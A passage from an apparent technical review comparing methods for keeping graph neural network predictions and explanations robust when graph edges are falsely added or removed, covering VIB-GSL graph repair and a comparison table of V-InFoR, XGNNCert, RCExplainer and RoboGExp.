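The remaining option is to remove the corruption before it reaches the model. *Graph Structure Learning with Variational Information Bottleneck* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces VIB-GSL, which does this by discarding the observed edges. It masks features that seem irrelevant to the task, computes a vector $z_u$ for each node from the remaining features, and connects nodes $u$ and $v$ with probability $\text{sigmoid}(z_u^\top z_v)$. A GNN then classifies the new graph. The training loss combines the error in predicting the true label with an information-bottleneck penalty on the vector for the whole graph.

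False edges can't affect the repaired graph unless the features depend on edges, as a count of each node's links would. Sun and colleagues tested this on Reddit discussion threads by adding or removing 25%, 50% or 75% of the edges. An ordinary graph convolutional network lost 5% of its accuracy when a quarter of the edges were removed and 10% when the same number were added, while VIB-GSL showed no such loss. With no edges changed, VIB-GSL raised the network's accuracy from 73.6% to 77.5%.

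Rebuilding the useful connections from features works only if the features contain enough information. If a molecule's features record only the type of each atom, VIB-GSL gives every carbon–carbon pair the same probability of being connected, so a ring of six carbons would be indistinguishable from a chain of six. The robust classifier that Dai, Tang and colleagues published in 2023 is less drastic, but it also relies on features.

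Sun and colleagues didn't test explanations, and repairing the graph can lead an explainer to explain the wrong prediction. Suppose the node whose neighbours have values 3, 0 and 0 gains three false neighbours with value 0. Its mean falls to 0.5, and the deployed model labels it negative. A perfect repair removes the false neighbours and restores the mean to 1. An explainer run on the repaired graph then gives the edge to 3 as the reason for a positive label. That is correct for the repaired graph, but the user asked why the model labelled the node negative.

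The mismatch is harder to notice under minor corruption. If the false neighbour has the value 5, the label is positive both before and after the repair. The deployed model relied more on the false edge, but the explanation still points to the edge to 3, so someone investigating an attack would miss the most important evidence.

The mismatch disappears if the organisation also uses the repaired graph for its predictions. With VIB-GSL, this means replacing the deployed model, because VIB-GSL trains the repair and the classifier together. The repair then becomes part of the decision, so a full explanation would have to cover why the repair added or removed particular edges.

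Li, Pang and colleagues point out that a robust classifier still needs a robust explainer. Even when a small perturbation can't change the predicted label, it can change the explanation if some edges have nearly equal scores.

### Comparisons with V-InFoR

The methods protect different things, so "robust" means something different for each of them.

| Method | Aim under corruption | Support for robustness | Explains the existing model? | Type of corruption |
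|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-InFoR | Sufficient and necessary explanations | Average scores in tests | Yes | Minor and severe |
| XGNNCert | Same label and at least $\lambda$ of the same edges | Proof for a limited number of changes | No, it explains a vote | Minor; it prevents severe corruption within the limit |
| RCExplainer | Similar ranking of edges | Tests with random noise | Yes, if piecewise-linear | Minor |
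| RoboGExp | An explanation that stays sufficient and necessary | Definition covers every set of $k$ flips, but checking it is hard | Yes | Minor |
| VIB-GSL | Accurate predictions | Classification tests only | No, it trains a new one | Both, by replacing the edges |

XGNNCert's explanations changed far less than V-InFoR's in the 2025 test with two changed edges, which is the only comparison on the same graphs. Li, Pang and colleagues write that RCExplainer was also ineffective against this attack, but the results they cite include only V-InFoR. Qiu and colleagues didn't test V-InFoR, and they left out RCExplainer because its published code didn't cover node classification.

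None of these studies compares certification, robust witnesses and graph repair on the same graphs. Even a shared dataset wouldn't show which is best, because XGNNCert and VIB-GSL change the model. A fair test would score each explanation against the model it describes and separately record how much accuracy that model lost.
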